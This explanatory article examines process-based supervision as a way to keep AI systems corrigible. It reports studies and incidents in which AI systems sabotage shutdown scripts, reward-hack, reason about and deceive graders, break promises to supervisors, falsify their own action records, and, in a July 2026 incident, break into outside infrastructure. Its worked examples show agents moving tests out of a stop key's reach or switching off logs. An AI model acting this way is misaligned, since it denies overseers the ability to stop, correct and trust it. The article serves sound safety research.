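# Process-based supervision as a way to keep AI systems corrigible

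## What do corrigibility, outcome rewards and process-based supervision mean?

Process-based supervision trains artificial intelligence (AI) systems on judgements of the steps they take instead of the results they reach. Its best-known use is in mathematics, where graders mark each line of a model's solution. Some AI safety researchers also expect it to help keep AI systems corrigible, which roughly means disposed to let the people in charge stop, correct and retrain them.

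Developers commonly let a language model attempt a task and reward the attempts that succeed. This strengthens whatever behaviour led to the success. Proponents of process-based supervision worry that such behaviour may include keeping people from interfering.

For example, an online shop charges the wrong sales tax on some orders, and its owners ask a coding agent, a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands, to fix the error. An automatic test suite checks the result. A maintainer watches the agent work and can press a stop key at any time to halt the job or change the instructions.

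### Corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the concept and defines a corrigible agent as one that "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction". The paper lists four minimum requirements. The agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it builds new subsystems or modifies itself.

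The phrase "tolerates or assists" covers two different dispositions. Passive acceptance, in the tax repair, means that the agent halts when the maintainer presses the stop key and does not disguise what it was doing. An agent that actively helps also restores the stop key or tells the maintainer if a change to the settings has disabled it, and makes sure that any helper program it has started will halt too. *Corrigibility in AI systems*, a research proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a less demanding definition, under which corrigible agents have no incentives to manipulate, resist or deceive their operators. An agent indifferent to the stop key would meet that definition but would not repair the key if it broke.

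Soares and colleagues explain why a machine might resist correction by starting from an idealised agent that always picks the action it expects to produce the most of some quantity U. Such an agent expects less U if its programmers switch it off or give it another goal, so for almost any U, it has reason to stop them. They then study a simple case in which an agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. Suppose the designers reward the agent for shutting down after a press. If the reward is too small, the agent gains by keeping the programmers away from the button, and if it is too large, the agent gains by provoking them to press it, possibly by doing deliberate harm. A reward exactly equal to the value of carrying on removes both incentives in this simple case, but none of the proposals they examined met all of their requirements.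 Nayebi (2026) restates those requirements as the definition of corrigibility.

Soares and colleagues also reject the obvious fix of penalizing the agent for deception. A penalty leaves the agent's original reason to deceive in place and gives it a reason to look for deceptions that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They would prefer an agent that never acquires an incentive to deceive.

A language model acquires its dispositions in training rather than starting with a fixed utility function U. Training can weaken these dispositions as well as strengthen them. Corrigibility erosion is the gradual weakening, during training, of a system's disposition to accept correction.

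### Outcome rewards and credit assignment

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. The model makes an attempt, a scoring rule turns the attempt into a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model so that well-scored behaviour becomes more probable and badly scored behaviour less so. A language model's attempt is a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Often it begins with a chain of thought, text that the model writes for itself before it acts or answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check of the result supplies the number. For the tax repair that check is the test suite:

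R = 1 if the tests pass, R = 0 if they fail.

This is an outcome reward because it depends only on the final result. By the time *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) came out, most RLVR research relied on outcome rewards alone, following the success of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1.

One number now has to train thousands of tokens. Credit assignment is the way an algorithm decides which earlier actions to strengthen or weaken after a reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does this rather bluntly. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt receives an "advantage":

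advantage = (R − the group's average R) ÷ the group's standard deviation of R.

Every token in the attempt then gets that same advantage. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) formally places the reward on the last token of a correct answer and gives all other tokens zero. But a token's credit is the sum of the rewards from that token onward, and *PAMT* (2026) explains that this sum is the same at every position when the only reward comes at the end.

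Suppose the agent attempts the tax repair four times. In two attempts it launches the tests in a background process that the stop key does not reach, finishes, and passes. In the other two it launches them normally, the maintainer interrupts, and the unfinished repair fails. The average reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which gives every token of the passing attempts +1 and every token of the failing attempts −1. The command that put the tests out of the maintainer's reach becomes more probable, although nobody scored it. Over many attempts, habits that turn up as often in failures as in successes tend to cancel out, while a habit that helps the agent finish does not. (The case is invented, of course, and it supposes that people interrupt the agent during training, or that something in training stands in for them.)

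*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that rewards can shape behaviour that nobody grades. Models had to write a run of filler tokens and then give the product of two four-digit numbers, and they were rewarded only if the product was exactly right. Although the content of the filler wasn't scored, the models still learned useful ways of writing it, because the choice of filler changed the probability of a correct answer.

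Reward hacking is when a system earns high reward through behaviour that its designers would reject if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single-step from multi-step hacks. Writing code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected totals is a single-step hack, because one action is enough. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps that earn the reward only in combination. For example, the agent might first move the tests out of the stop key's reach, then use the uninterrupted time to collect the reward.

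### Two ideas under one name

An obvious response is to score the steps as well. The overseer, meaning the person, model or procedure that judges a system's steps during training, gives each of the n steps in the repair its own step-level reward, and the total becomes

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ.

"Process-based supervision" can mean just this or something considerably stronger, and the argument that it keeps AI systems corrigible depends on which version a developer has adopted.

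In the machine-learning literature, "process-based supervision" usually means grading each reasoning step for correctness. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked human annotators to mark the first major mistake in a model's solutions to school mathematics problems. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. The researchers used these labels to train a process reward model (PRM), which scores individual reasoning steps. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, did the same on a larger scale, with 800,000 labels of "positive", "negative" or "neutral" on steps from about 75,000 solutions. Their aim was accuracy. They used the PRM to pick the best of many finished solutions, and did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote them. OpenAI's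 announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), nonetheless credited the method with the safety benefit of training a model to produce reasoning that people endorse.

The stronger idea comes from AI safety, and Paul Christiano stated it first. In 2014 he proposed approval-directed agents, which take whichever action their overseer would rate most highly instead of pursuing a goal. The research organisation Ought developed the contrast between process and outcome, mainly in *The spectrum* (2022). Ought argues that if designers do not optimise a system for how well it works empirically, they must judge it mainly by whether its structure is right. Engineers, for example, expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, without having watched similar telescopes unfold in space.

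Ought uses the example of a business adviser to show how this applies to training. An outcome-based adviser learns from the returns on its trades, product launches and hiring decisions, so training favours decisions that look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser learns from a supervisor who uses AI tools to help judge each decision in advance, so training favours decisions that look good before their results are known. Ought also allows for mixtures, such as an adviser that imitates human decisions but uses an opaque predictor of long-term returns to choose among options that look equally good.

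Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI strategy, then took up the idea, citing Ought and mainly crediting Christiano, as Steven Byrnes reports in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*. Ought's version relies on breaking a task into pieces that people can understand, but Karnofsky's, as Byrnes reads it, does not. Its essential rule is that no training signal may pass back through a period in which the system acted in the world and the consequences unfolded.

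MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is a Google DeepMind method that optimises each step only for its immediate reward. That reward includes approval, which is the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. The overseer may think about the future as much as it likes when making the forecast, but the step's actual later consequences never affect its reward, so MONA is process-based supervision in the strict sense.

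Grading steps for correctness does not bring the strict rule with it. In the process version of GRPO, as *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* sets it out, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of all steps that end at or after that token. Step t therefore receives credit for

rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ,

where the strict sense would allow it rₜ alone. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) goes further and scores single tokens, but it adds those scores to the advantage that GRPO computes from the final answer. The grading could hardly be finer, and the outcome still reaches every token.

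In the tax repair example, what the agent learns depends on whether later rewards count toward earlier steps. Suppose the overseer gives 0.8 to launching the tests normally and 0.6 to launching them in the background, which looks untidy, but doesn't notice the effect on the stop key. The remaining steps earn 2 points if the agent finishes and nothing if the maintainer stops it, which happens in a quarter of normal runs and in none of the background runs. If later rewards count, the normal launch earns an average of 0.8 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.3 and the background launch earns 0.6 + 2 = 2.6. Training then teaches the agent to launch the tests in the background, where the maintainer can't stop it, even though the overseer gave that step a lower grade. If each step earns only its own grade, the agent learns the normal launch because 0.8 is higher than 0.6.

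Farquhar and colleagues argue more generally that combining step scores with ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a process that both looks good and achieves a high outcome, so undetected bad strategies survive and become harder to spot. The strict rule does not correct the grades themselves, so an overseer who preferred background launches would teach the system to use them with or without the rule.

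Outcomes can also influence the grades given to individual steps. One of the reward models that Uesato and colleagues trained scores every step, but it was trained on labels that recorded only whether the whole solution ended in the right answer, so its scores are forecasts of the outcome. To prevent this, Farquhar and colleagues require that approval not depend on direct observation of what an action led to. If an overseer lets the whole attempt play out and calculates the grades from the final reward, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning.

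People probably still confuse the two ideas because Uesato and colleagues discuss both. Their experiments concern correct reasoning, but they also argue that process-based feedback avoids incentives to tamper. An assistant that learns from total user satisfaction might steer people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. If users rate each action separately, a shift in taste cannot raise the reward of the action that caused it, so training does not select for such steering. That argument is about the strict sense, which one of the paper's training procedures comes close to meeting because it treats every step as a separate episode. The model writes 96 candidates for the next step, the PRM picks one, and the solution continues from there. But that PRM began as a copy of the model that had learned from final answers.

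### Thoughts, proposals and actions

An overseer can grade an agent's private chain of thought, the steps it proposes, or the actions it takes in the world. In the tax repair, the chain of thought might include the remark that the maintainer usually checks in after ten minutes. The proposed step might be "run the full test suite in the background". The action is the command the computer executes.

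Work on mathematics blurs the difference between reasoning and acting because, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge, reasoning steps are the only actions in a school mathematics problem. They add that the distinction between process and outcome applies to any sequence of actions. They also warn that written reasoning need not match the computation inside the network. A grader could therefore approve every line of the agent's notes even though the agent chose the background launch for reasons that appear nowhere in them.

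In Karnofsky's version, as Byrnes describes it, the system thinks in a sealed environment, with no live internet connection or human contact, and then prints a proposed step. For a small random share of these proposals, people halt the system and judge how reasonable the step looks before it is carried out. The resulting update applies only to what the system did since its previous step. A simple program can execute all other proposals immediately, so the system can work at normal speed. Nobody needs to read the system's thinking, so five hours of inscrutable brainstorming followed by a proposal to send an email would still count as process-based supervision.

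Byrnes at first found this close to a shell game, and the objection has some force because a proposal is itself the outcome of the thinking that led to it. Within a single step, credit assignment works just as it did on the filler tokens. A grade for the proposal strengthens whatever thoughts tended to produce well-graded proposals, including thoughts about how to please the auditor. The strict rule removes the link from a step to its effects in the world, so how much it achieves depends on how much a system can do within one step. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as a stretch that ends with a reward or with a response from the environment.

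Grading actions also satisfies the strict rule if the overseer judges the command as issued. For example, the overseer can object to running tests in the background because the stop key can't stop them there. But if the overseer waits to see whether the tests passed and grades the launch on that, the reward depends on the outcome again.

Byrnes aims process-based supervision at erosion, in which a system makes small evasions of control, does better at its task because of them, and is reinforced in training until it makes bolder ones. Byrnes does not expect the method to solve goal misgeneralisation, in which a system behaves well throughout training but later turns on its overseers, because it has learned an aim that matched the intended one in training and departs from it in new situations. The method may also carry an alignment tax, the capability or money that developers give up to make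 a system safer, since an agent that never learns from results will miss good strategies its overseer cannot foresee. The claim to examine is that an AI system will remain disposed to accept correction, retraining and shutdown if developers reward its steps only on an overseer's judgement and never on their later results.

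## Do outcome rewards make models harder to correct?

The argument for process-based supervision presupposes that training on results does some harm, namely that it gradually teaches a system to get round the people who supervise it. A little algebra shows when this would happen. Suppose that at some point in a task an agent can either leave a check in place or evade it. Let p be the probability that it evades the check, q₁ its chance of earning the reward if it does, and q₀ its chance if it doesn't. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the simplest kind of reinforcement learning shifts the agent's inclination to evade (strictly, the log-odds of p) in proportion to

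p(1 − p)(q₁ − q₀).

In the tax repair, q₁ is 1 because the stop key doesn't reach a background run, and q₀ is 0.75 because the maintainer stops a quarter of the normal runs. Since q₁ is larger, training favours the background run. This push from training is tiny when only one attempt in a thousand evades the stop key and about 250 times as strong when half do, so a habit of this kind could stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly.

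Reviewers can reduce the reward for evasion. If they catch a fraction d of the evasions and score those attempts at zero, evasion raises the agent's expected reward only if (1 − d)q₁ > q₀, which in this example means they catch fewer than one in four. Catching half would teach the agent either to leave the stop key alone or to find forms of evasion that reviewers catch less often.

The formula omits two conditions. First, an agent can learn to evade an overseer only if one appears in training, and much of RLVR consists of mathematics problems that nobody interrupts. Second, a habit of getting around test suites and sandboxes reduces corrigibility only if it carries over to legitimate overseers, such as a maintainer who wants to change the agent's instructions. Most research so far addresses only one step in the path from outcome rewards to reduced corrigibility.

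### Reasoning about graders

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined checkpoints from the reinforcement learning that built up the capabilities of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, before OpenAI had applied any safety training. Checkpoints are copies of a model saved at successive points in training. The researchers searched the chains of thought for what they call metagaming, which is reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model has been given.

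A narrower measure was the share of samples in which the model wrote that it seemed to be in an alignment test. Averaged over a set of alignment tests, this share rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. It stayed at zero on capability tests, but metagaming in the broad sense rose there too. The model also searched its environment for a grader more often. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the change, because in a test that gives the model an incentive to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

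In one test, the model learned that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to underperform. Its remarks about evaluation became more common over training in this version, but not when the rule was reversed so that a low score would block deployment.

The model's behaviour is harder to summarise. In one test, the model fills in a private survey that will decide what powers it receives in a later deployment. It is then asked for a copy for a safety board, which will refuse the upgrades if the answers look too power-seeking, so it has an incentive to alter the copy. During training, the model reasoned more about oversight in this test, but its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated with no significant net change. That is only mildly reassuring, since the rate was high from the start, and in many of the other alignment tests it either rose or stayed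 high.

Successful reward hacking remained very rare across the training environments while metagaming grew. If the algebra above explained that growth, we would expect the model to have cheated in training and earned reward for it. But thinking about the grader can increase reward without any cheating. For example, a programmer who wonders what the hidden tests will check is likely to write code that handles more cases. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suspect that metagaming is broadly useful for earning reward, and this may be all that the training strengthened. A model must be able to reason about oversight before it can deliberately evade it, but it can have that ability without ever using it for evasion.

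OpenAI's later training had uneven effects. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming in the log test fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the test where a high score blocks deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the log test improved because the model had better motives or because it had stopped writing down its thoughts about metagaming.

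### Following the grader

Because written reasoning is an uncertain guide to why a model acts, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to measure the grader's influence on behaviour directly. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To change those beliefs, they fine-tuned copies of a model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers. One copy learned, for example, that OpenAI's automatic grader favours list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) while OpenAI's leadership favours ordinary loops. Another copy learned the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy writes list comprehensions, the measure is

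R(grader favours them, leadership doesn't) − R(leadership favours them, grader doesn't).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers gave the two parties opposing preferences because, in early trials with only one party's preference, models tended to infer that everyone else shared it.

They applied the method to four checkpoints of the same o3 run, using three choices of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the other parties grew from the early to the late checkpoint. The gaps between those other parties changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The grader's gain was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

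A preference for loops doesn't matter for safety, so the researchers ran the same test on honesty. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted editing tool, but then needs that tool to finish the job. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader believed to reward finishing the task | Grader believed to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
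| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model can falsify regulatory reports, produced the same pattern. Both results matter for corrigibility because an agent that breaks such a promise deceives its supervisor. But the late checkpoint was also more honest than the earlier one when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. Training seems to have made the model more responsive to whatever it expects the grader to reward, good or bad. A developer could conceivably use this, because such a model would presumably shut down on request if it expected a reward for doing so. The responsiveness becomes dangerous when the grader rewards behavior the developers don't want, or when the model concludes that nobody is grading.

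The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, with no parallel run using a different kind of reward. Another part of the study comes closer to having a control. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models it had trained on coding tasks with rewards for accepted solutions and no process-based supervision. Both had learned to alter the test files. On the choice between list comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2. Rewarding a model for hacking, at least, appears to make it more reward-seeking.

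Højmark and colleagues also review similar evidence from Anthropic's accounts of its own models. A monitor that reads internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, including some where neither the prompt nor the chain of thought mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased over training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, it earned less reward, so the representation was apparently helping it score.

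### From reward hacking to wider misalignment

Reward hacking in coding exercises matters for corrigibility mainly because it can lead to misbehavior elsewhere, as MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025. They gave models some knowledge of particular hacks, either in the prompt or through invented documents, and then trained them with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production environments. Models that learned to hack then misbehaved in unrelated evaluations, a pattern researchers call emergent misalignment.

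Outsiders could not check this on Anthropic's own models, so Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the work with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, in a coding environment with three deliberate loopholes. One loophole let a program exit before the tests had run and still count as a success. Four fifths of the reward depended on passing the tests, and the rest on setting out the reasoning in the required format. For comparison, they ran the same training with the loopholes closed.

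In one version, the prompt described the hacks and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway under most settings. Most of them then behaved worse than the comparison models on two tests, one for attempts to disrupt a monitor and one for attempts to frame a colleague. In the four runs the researchers single out as most misaligned, rates ranged from 1% to 18% on the monitor test and from 4% to 27% on the colleague test. The same models gave misaligned answers at most 3.5% of the time on two sets of general questions. The largest model, gpt-oss-120b, hardly changed in this version, and its overall misalignment score fell when the researchers combined the prompts with the invented documents.

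In two of the four models, reading the invented documents about reward hacking raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning, an increase that MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found. Part of the effect may therefore come from what the documents led the models to associate with hacking, rather than from the rewards.

Of these tests, monitor disruption is the closest to corrigibility. The comparison models also learned from outcome rewards, but they had no loophole that earned reward. The extra misalignment is thus an effect of successful hacking rather than of outcome rewards as such, although one of the small comparison models did drift slightly towards misalignment without such a loophole. A developer who could close every loophole might have little reason to worry about this effect. Proponents of process-based supervision would answer that no developer can do so, and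 OpenAI acknowledges that some hacks still get through its training despite constant patching.

Other studies have found limited spread or none. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests on the o3 checkpoints and found no misaligned behaviour, though there was so little successful hacking in that run that there may have been nothing to spread. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026), models trained in four games with built-in loopholes learned tricks such as behaving safely only when the situation looked like a test, or changing a score field they could reach. These tricks carried over to other settings in limited ways. The models' ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved while they were learning to cheat, so a developer who watched only the performance figures would have missed the cheating in those cases.

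### Shutdown tests

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran the experiments that most resemble the tax repair. It gave models simple mathematics problems and, partway through, warned them that their computer was about to shut down. In the initial version of the experiment, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. When the prompt also told models to allow the shutdown, three OpenAI reasoning models still sometimes disabled the mechanism, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every trial.

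Palisade's explanation is that training rewards models for getting past obstacles, and a shutdown script is an obstacle. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, think the models were more likely confused about which instruction took priority, because the prompt told them to finish the problems but also to accept a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) agree in *Instrumental Choices* that ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to wording can account for much of the behaviour.

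Palisade found that clearer instructions reduced the sabotage but did not always end it. OpenAI's codex-mini disabled the script in 47% of trials even when the prompt clearly told it to allow the shutdown whether or not it had finished. The two explanations may also be compatible. If training has taught a model to put finishing first, the model will tend to resolve unclear instructions in favour of finishing. A maintainer who stops an agent in the middle of a job has seldom spelled out beforehand which instructions take priority, but would still want it to stop.

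However, these tests are weak evidence about training because they compare finished products from different companies, which differ in far more than their rewards. The Claude and Gemini models were also trained with reinforcement learning, and some developers may have trained their models directly to accept shutdown. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of outcome rewards on o3.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues placed ten models in seven realistic office and engineering tasks, each with an official procedure and a forbidden or permitted shortcut, such as tampering with shutdown controls or taking another team's budget. They varied the conditions in eight ways. Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while stressing that success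 was critical had no comparable effect. Models seem to have taken the shortcut mainly when they could not finish the task otherwise. That fits a learned drive to complete tasks better than a general wish to survive, but the study did not compare checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, so it cannot show where such a drive came from.

### Sixteen checkpoints of OLMo-3

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) compares 16 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies from each stage of its training. The model learned first from example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then from pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), and finally from RLVR. Each checkpoint answered the same 76 prompts, which probe for behaviour that would help an agent pursue almost any goal,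 such as evading shutdown, hiding unwanted behaviour and appearing aligned for strategic reasons. The language model GPT-4o scored the answers, and a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored them again as a check.

| Stage | Answers showing such behaviour | Agreement between the two judges |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| After DPO, before RLVR | 38.2% | 64.5% |
| RLVR, step 175 | 34.2% | 65.8% |
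| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% | 55.3% |
| RLVR, step 275 | 38.2% | 61.8% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 88.2% |

By the end of RLVR, the rate had fallen to less than half its original level. If outcome rewards steadily eroded corrigibility, it should have risen throughout. The rate also fell in a larger, 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4% at the end.

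The early rise from 25.0% to 46.1% is less solid than those figures suggest. About 13 of the 21 points appeared before RLVR began, during a stage that uses no outcome reward. The peak at step 200 is six prompts out of 76 above the level at the start of RLVR, and the neighbouring checkpoints are close to that starting level. The two judges also agreed least at step 200. The later decline is larger and lasts over many checkpoints. The paper's statistical tests support it, although the p-values in the abstract differ from those in the body.

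The decline may be only weak evidence against the causal story. Alparslan and colleagues note that checking mathematics or coding answers gives a model little direct incentive for self-preservation or strategic deception. In the algebra above, q₁ − q₀ would then be close to zero, so we would not expect evasion to grow. This might somewhat reassure a developer whose training tasks are as narrow as OLMo-3's, but agents that work for hours in an environment full of permissions and monitors have much more to gain from evasion.

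The study also scores what a model writes about a scenario, not what it does with a working stop key. It acknowledges that later training may have made the model less likely to express such ideas without removing whatever causes them. The study also cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens, so a checkpoint that thinks longer before answering might look better than it is.

### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and a Redwood researcher investigated on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged messages, and that about 700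 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers.

The agents directed this behaviour at the grader on a startling scale, and some deceptively falsified parts of the record of their own actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents always said they were trying to trick the automatic scorer, never people. OpenAI's own technical report on the incident also found little evidence that the agents tried to thwart human reviewers. An agent that deceives an automatic overseer is hard to trust with a human one, but the distinction matters for judging whether the models had become resistant to human correction or excessively focused on a score.

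Wijk and colleagues could not determine what produced the behaviour, because they had no version of the main model with a different training history and their agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. Impossible tasks, long running times and encouragement from other agents also contributed. No model had ever solved 22% of the benchmark's tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. According to The Decoder, METR had called before the report came out for broader independent inquiries to examine, among other things, whether this kind of misbehaviour resulted from particular reinforcement learning runs.

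OpenAI's researchers reviewed the training of the models involved and found cases that closely match the causal story. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access, copied the original and earned the reward. Another had to give a post a timestamp that its interface could not set, so it obtained administrator rights, set the time and also earned a reward. Cheating became more frequent over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and out-of-bounds probing of the environment increased over part of one run.

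These records are valuable because they come from real training rather than a laboratory imitation. However, there was no comparison run in which the same tricks earned no reward, so some of the increase might reflect growing skill rather than growing inclination. The behaviour also depended heavily on the setting. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. That is hard to reconcile with a general and lasting loss of corrigibility, though a developer would not want to depend on the right instructions always being in place.

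The evidence so far suggests that reinforcement learning on results can make a model attend more closely to its grader and act more on what it infers the grader will reward. The best measurements come from one OpenAI training run, but Anthropic's models and the models Redwood trained to hack show signs of the same effect. The evidence that corrigibility steadily declines is much weaker. The OLMo-3 rates eventually fell, the shutdown tests do not follow any model through its training, and reward hacking leads to broader misalignment in some models but not others. None of these studies trains the same model under two kinds of reward and checks at intervals whether it still lets people stop and retrain it. MONA's experiments compare two kinds of reward, but they measure reward hacking, not whether the model accepts correction. For now, the problem that process-based supervision has to solve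 is narrower than its proponents describe, namely that outcome rewards can train a model to work out what its grader will miss.

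## How could process-based supervision remove the incentive to evade oversight?

An agent that learns from results learns to evade oversight because doing so helps it earn a reward later. Strict process-based supervision removes this link between evasion and later reward.

### The two objectives

In ordinary reinforcement learning, as Farquhar and colleagues set it out, training pushes the agent at each step i towards the action a that maximises

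r(sᵢ, a) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … + γⁿ⁻ⁱ r(sₙ, aₙ)].

The state sᵢ is the situation the agent faces at step i, and r is the reward for taking a given action in a given state, so the first term is the immediate reward. The square brackets hold the rewards from all later steps, through the last step, n. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much a later reward counts. E is the average over everything that might happen next, given how the agent tends to behave and how its surroundings respond.

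The incentive to evade oversight comes from the terms in brackets. Moving the tests out of the stop key's reach brings no immediate reward, but it raises the rewards that follow. Setting γ to zero would delete those terms and leave a myopic agent, one that learns only from immediate reward. That agent would have no reason to move the tests, but it would also have no reason to open the tax code, since reading a file brings no reward by itself.

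MONA restores a reason to do useful preparatory work by adding approval. Its objective is

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward for the step (the I is for "instantaneous") and rᴬ is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In the tax repair, rᴵ is zero until the step in which the tests run, while rᴬ is high for opening the file that calculates the tax. Neither term includes anything that happens in later steps.

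Both objectives can produce an agent that acts with the future in mind, but the foresight comes from different sources. Under the ordinary objective, the algorithm reinforces whatever led to the rewards the agent received, whether or not anyone understands why it worked. Farquhar and colleagues call this foresight via optimisation. Under MONA, a person or model judges an action's likely consequences and grades it accordingly, which they call foresight via reward. The agent can still come up with plans the overseer would never have thought of, provided it can make their value clear.

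Rohin Shah, one of MONA's developers, stresses that the work is mainly about whether rewards also reinforce earlier steps. Its main experiments isolate this by giving both kinds of agent identical feedback.

### A log that the agent can switch off

Suppose the tax-repair agent can leave its command log on or switch it off at step 1. It then writes a repair, which passes the tests 90% of the time. A reviewer who can read the log finds that a third of the passing repairs used a forbidden shortcut and scores those at zero. The expected final reward is therefore 0.6 with the log on and 0.9 with it off. The agent currently switches the log off in 10% of its attempts.

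As before, the push that training gives to a choice is p(1 − p) times the choice's advantage, where p is the agent's current probability of making it. Under the ordinary objective (with γ = 1), the advantage is the difference in expected final reward. Under MONA, it is the difference in approval, because neither option earns any immediate reward. All the numbers are illustrative.

| What trains the choice at step 1 | Log on | Log off | Push towards switching off |
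|---|---|---|---|
| Expected final reward | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 = +0.027 |
| Approval from a sceptical overseer | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 × 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.018 |
| Approval after the agent has persuaded the overseer | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = +0.009 |

Ordinary training makes the agent switch the log off more often. Training with the sceptical overseer makes it do so less often, even though switching the log off would still raise the final reward. That reward still trains the last step, where the agent learns to write repairs that pass, but it isn't used to train the earlier decision about the log.

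The agent gains nothing by switching off the log if the sceptical overseer sees no good reason to do so, even if the overseer hasn't guessed that the log would expose shortcuts. Farquhar and colleagues make the same point with an agent trained to earn money by using a computer. Suppose it discovers ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code in its outgoing messages. Ordinary training could teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent gains nothing by compressing the code, because doing so looks no better to the overseer than leaving the code alone. This holds even if the overseer never thought of compression as a way past the scanner.

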